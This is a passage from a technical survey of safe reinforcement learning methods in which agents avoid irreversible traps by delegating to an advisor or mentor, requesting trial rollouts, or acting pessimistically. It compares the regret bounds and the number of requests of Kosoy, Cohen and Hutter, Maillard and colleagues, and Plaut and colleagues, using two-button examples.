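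The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes an environment and the advisor's behaviour in it, and the advisor meets both conditions in all of them. The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling that divides time into equal intervals.

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis according to the current probabilities and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each step, it checks the planned action against all remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
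3. After each step, it updates the probabilities, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

With ordinary posterior sampling, one wrong draw can lead the agent into a trap. The check in the second step prevents this as long as the true hypothesis is still among those remaining, because an action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe under all of them. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, but Kosoy accepts this risk so that a very unlikely hypothesis cannot stop the agent from acting.

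### The two buttons with an advisor

In the two-button example, the advisor always presses the good button, since the other one leads to the trap. Suppose the right button is good, but the agent draws the hypothesis that the left one is. The agent plans to press left, but it delegates because the advisor would never press left if the right button were good. The advisor presses right and receives a reward of 1, which refutes the hypothesis that left is good. After this one request, the agent always presses right. Its value is 100 in both environments, whereas no policy without help can guarantee more than 50.

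An advisor who usually acts badly can still be useful. Suppose we add the safe third button with a reward of 0.6, and the advisor presses it nine times out of ten and the good button otherwise. The advisor's own policy is worth 64. The agent delegates until the advisor first presses one of the other two buttons, which takes ten steps on average, and then presses that button forever. This policy is worth 96.7 in both environments.

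Tossing a coin between the two risky buttons would still score better than asking if we counted mistakes. The agent that asks is 3.3 below the optimum at every step until it gets its answer, so its sample complexity at δ = 0.05 is 29, compared with 1 for the coin toss.

### How the bound depends on the discount factor

Kosoy defines regret as the loss of discounted value from the start, V*(h₁) − V^π(h₁), multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. For γ close enough to 1, she proves that in each of the N environments this regret is at most of the order of

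N^(3/2) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

With high probability, the number of requests is of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). This leaves out a logarithm and some factors that depend on κ, the number of actions and the cost of errors that the agent can recover from.

If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows from 100 steps to a million. The bound on the share of value lost falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and the bound on requests to the advisor rises tenfold. The value at stake grows by a factor of 10,000, but the bound on the total loss grows by a factor of only 1,000, so regret is sublinear in the horizon.

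The number of requests is limited because requests give the agent information. The agent delegates only when it assigns a probability of at least η to the advisor sometimes taking the planned action and at least η to the advisor never taking it. The advisor's choice therefore provides, on average, information of at least order ηκ. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of requests is at most about ln N/(ηκ). Raising η reduces the number of requests but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy lets η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the intervals grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which makes every term in her regret bound shrink at the same rate.

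The bound is loose for short horizons. If we set its unspecified constant to 1, the bound in the two-button example at γ = 0.99 is about 1.07, which is more than the agent could lose. The settings also depend on γ, so the designer has to fix the horizon in advance. The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

### Trial runs and pessimism

An agent can also get outside information by testing its own plans. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) let the learner specify a policy and request a rollout, a trial run of that policy. In the two-button example, a trial press of the left button would show whether it leads to a trap. This method doesn't need an expert, but it needs a way to run the policy without real damage.

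Their algorithm's "active regret" grows as √T in a large class of MDPs with irreversible steps, and it requests only about log T steps of trial runs. UCRL2 achieves the same √T rate, up to a logarithmic factor, but only when the agent can always return to states it has left. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that both the regret bound and the number of trial runs become linear in T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

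Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume less about the advisor, whom they call a mentor. The mentor's policy only has to belong to a countable set of policies the agent considers possible. The true environment must also belong to a countable set of models, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum.

Their agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. To decide whether to ask, it samples a model and a mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the sampled policy's value in the sampled model exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

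In the two-button example with two equally likely models, the agent considers both models if β is at least one half. Each button then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers, and a mentor who knows the good button reveals it. At β = 0.4, the agent considers only one model, so it sees no danger and presses a button without asking. There is an even chance that this button is the fatal one.

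Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually comes close to or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. But they calculate both values from the current history, so an agent in a trap would meet this guarantee too. Protection against traps comes from a different theorem, which concerns events that have never happened and that belong to a chosen complexity class. With a suitable set of models and a high enough β, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the agent will never be the first to cause such an event, even if the designers can't define the event they fear.

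The mentor may still cause the event, after which the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is nearly the opposite of strong asymptotic optimality, which under the No Heaven assumption leads an agent to cause every event that stays accessible. The drawback is that the agent's beliefs are, in general, intractable to compute.

### Chances that multiply

Plaut and colleagues first set reward aside and consider only whether the agent avoids catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

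A sum of payoffs can look almost perfect even when the product is close to zero. The results below are for 10,000 steps with the same risk at each step.

| Risk per step | Average payoff | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.999999 | 99% |

An agent with a risk of 1/√T per step has sublinear regret when regret is measured by the sum. But its total risk is √T, so its chance of survival is roughly e^(−√T), which also tends to zero. For its chance of survival to approach 1, its total risk must tend to zero, which Plaut and colleagues call subconstant regret. The agent can achieve this because it knows T in advance and can be more careful in longer runs. Later success can't make up for an early error either, because in the two-button example the fatal press makes the whole product 0.

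The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Their example is an X-ray with a spot 3 mm or 3.1 mm wide, where the cancer risk is probably similar. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the description of the situation would have to place the two cases far apart for the assumption to hold.

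This assumption alone is not enough. If the number of requests is sublinear, the worst-case regret tends to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 100 requests, with L = 1. The agent must guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but there are about half a million of them, and the chance of surviving them all is about four in a million.

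A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues combine Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, with a rule for asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Hedge weights the candidate policies, adjusts the weights after occasional random requests to the mentor, and proposes an action. This limits how often the proposal differs from the mentor's choice. The agent also asks for help if it has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a similar enough situation, which limits the damage from any remaining error. If n numbers describe a situation, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

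### From survival to reward

An agent that only survives may earn very little reward. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues therefore return to total reward, in MDPs with irreversible steps and possibly infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total with the mentor's when each runs separately for T steps from the same starting state.

The proof splits this regret into two parts. The action part compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent visits. The state part compares the mentor's rewards along its own path with what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. If the mentor presses the good button and the agent presses the fatal one, the agent loses T in total. Only 1 of this belongs to the action part, because after the first press the mentor's actions would earn nothing in the trap either. The other T − 1 belongs to the state part.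 The γ-regret for this press is also only 1.

The work on catastrophe bounds the state part. Plaut and colleagues choose the payoffs to represent the probabilities of moving to particular states, and regret in the catastrophe problem is the agent's total shortfall in these payoffs over the run. If that regret is at most R, regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R, because one mistake can lose nearly all of the T rewards. This bound is sublinear only if R tends to zero. In the follow-up, R falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the bound on regret in reward grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring a logarithmic factor. The number of requests grows at the same rate.

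### How often the agent has to ask

The growth rates for requests differ widely. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except the log T for rollouts, so its last column compares only growth rates.

| Method | Requests grow as | At a horizon of 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Maillard and colleagues) | log T | 14 |
| Delegation (Kosoy) | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | 32 |
| Mentor, n = 1 (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
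| Mentor, n = 10 (the same algorithm) | T^(21/22) | 534,000 |

Kosoy's agent needs few requests because it chooses between finitely many hypotheses, and each answer rules some out or makes them less likely. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, the agent may never see the same state twice, and it must collect answers that cover an n-dimensional space. With ten dimensions, T^(21/22) falls to 1 per cent of T only when T reaches 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of requests.

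These measures also don't determine how much an answer is worth. Plaut and colleagues keep regret and requests as separate objectives because it's unclear how to trade one against the other. In the two-button example, a designer who cares about the worst case should be willing to give up as much as 50 units of value for one answer, because the answer raises the agent's guaranteed value by that amount.

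### When the advisor is wrong or knows too little

If the advisor in the two-button example presses the fatal button with probability q, an agent that delegates its first step enters the trap with probability q. The agent can't ask twice and compare the answers, because a delegated press takes effect immediately.

The advisor's errors can also mislead the agent later. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.9 and is harmless, and another gives 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of leading into a trap at each press. Kosoy's agent considers two hypotheses, that the second button is dangerous and that it is harmless. Because the agent treats everything the advisor does as safe, the first hypothesis implies that the advisor never presses that button. If the advisor presses it once by accident and avoids the trap, the agent gives the true hypothesis a probability of zero. It then presses the dangerous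 button at every step, which is worth about 50, while always pressing the harmless one is worth 90.

Comparing the agent with the mentor instead of the best policy avoids the need for a perfect advisor, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, and an agent with the same chance of survival can have zero regret. If the mentor's chance of survival tends to zero, subconstant regret becomes trivial to achieve. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

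An advisor can also be safe but know only part of the environment. Suppose there are two risky buttons and a safe one that gives 0.6, and the advisor knows only the safe one and always presses it. This breaks Kosoy's second condition. Her agent repeatedly plans to press a risky button, can't confirm that it is safe, and delegates. The advisor's press is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent stays out of the trap, but its value is 60 and it delegates for ever.

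Cohen and Hutter's agent does better here. Once it has learnt that the mentor always presses the safe button, it expects no gain from asking and presses that button itself. Its value is also 60, which satisfies their theorem because the mentor earns no more. Its regret, as measured in the 2025 follow-up, is at most zero. But suppose there is no safe button and the mentor tosses a coin to choose between the two risky ones. An agent that does the same also has zero expected regret against the mentor, although it enters the trap half the time.

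The agent also has to recognise when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure exactly how far a new situation is from those for which it already has an answer, and they note that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably in practice is still a major open problem. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask, so even a perfect advisor can't help it.
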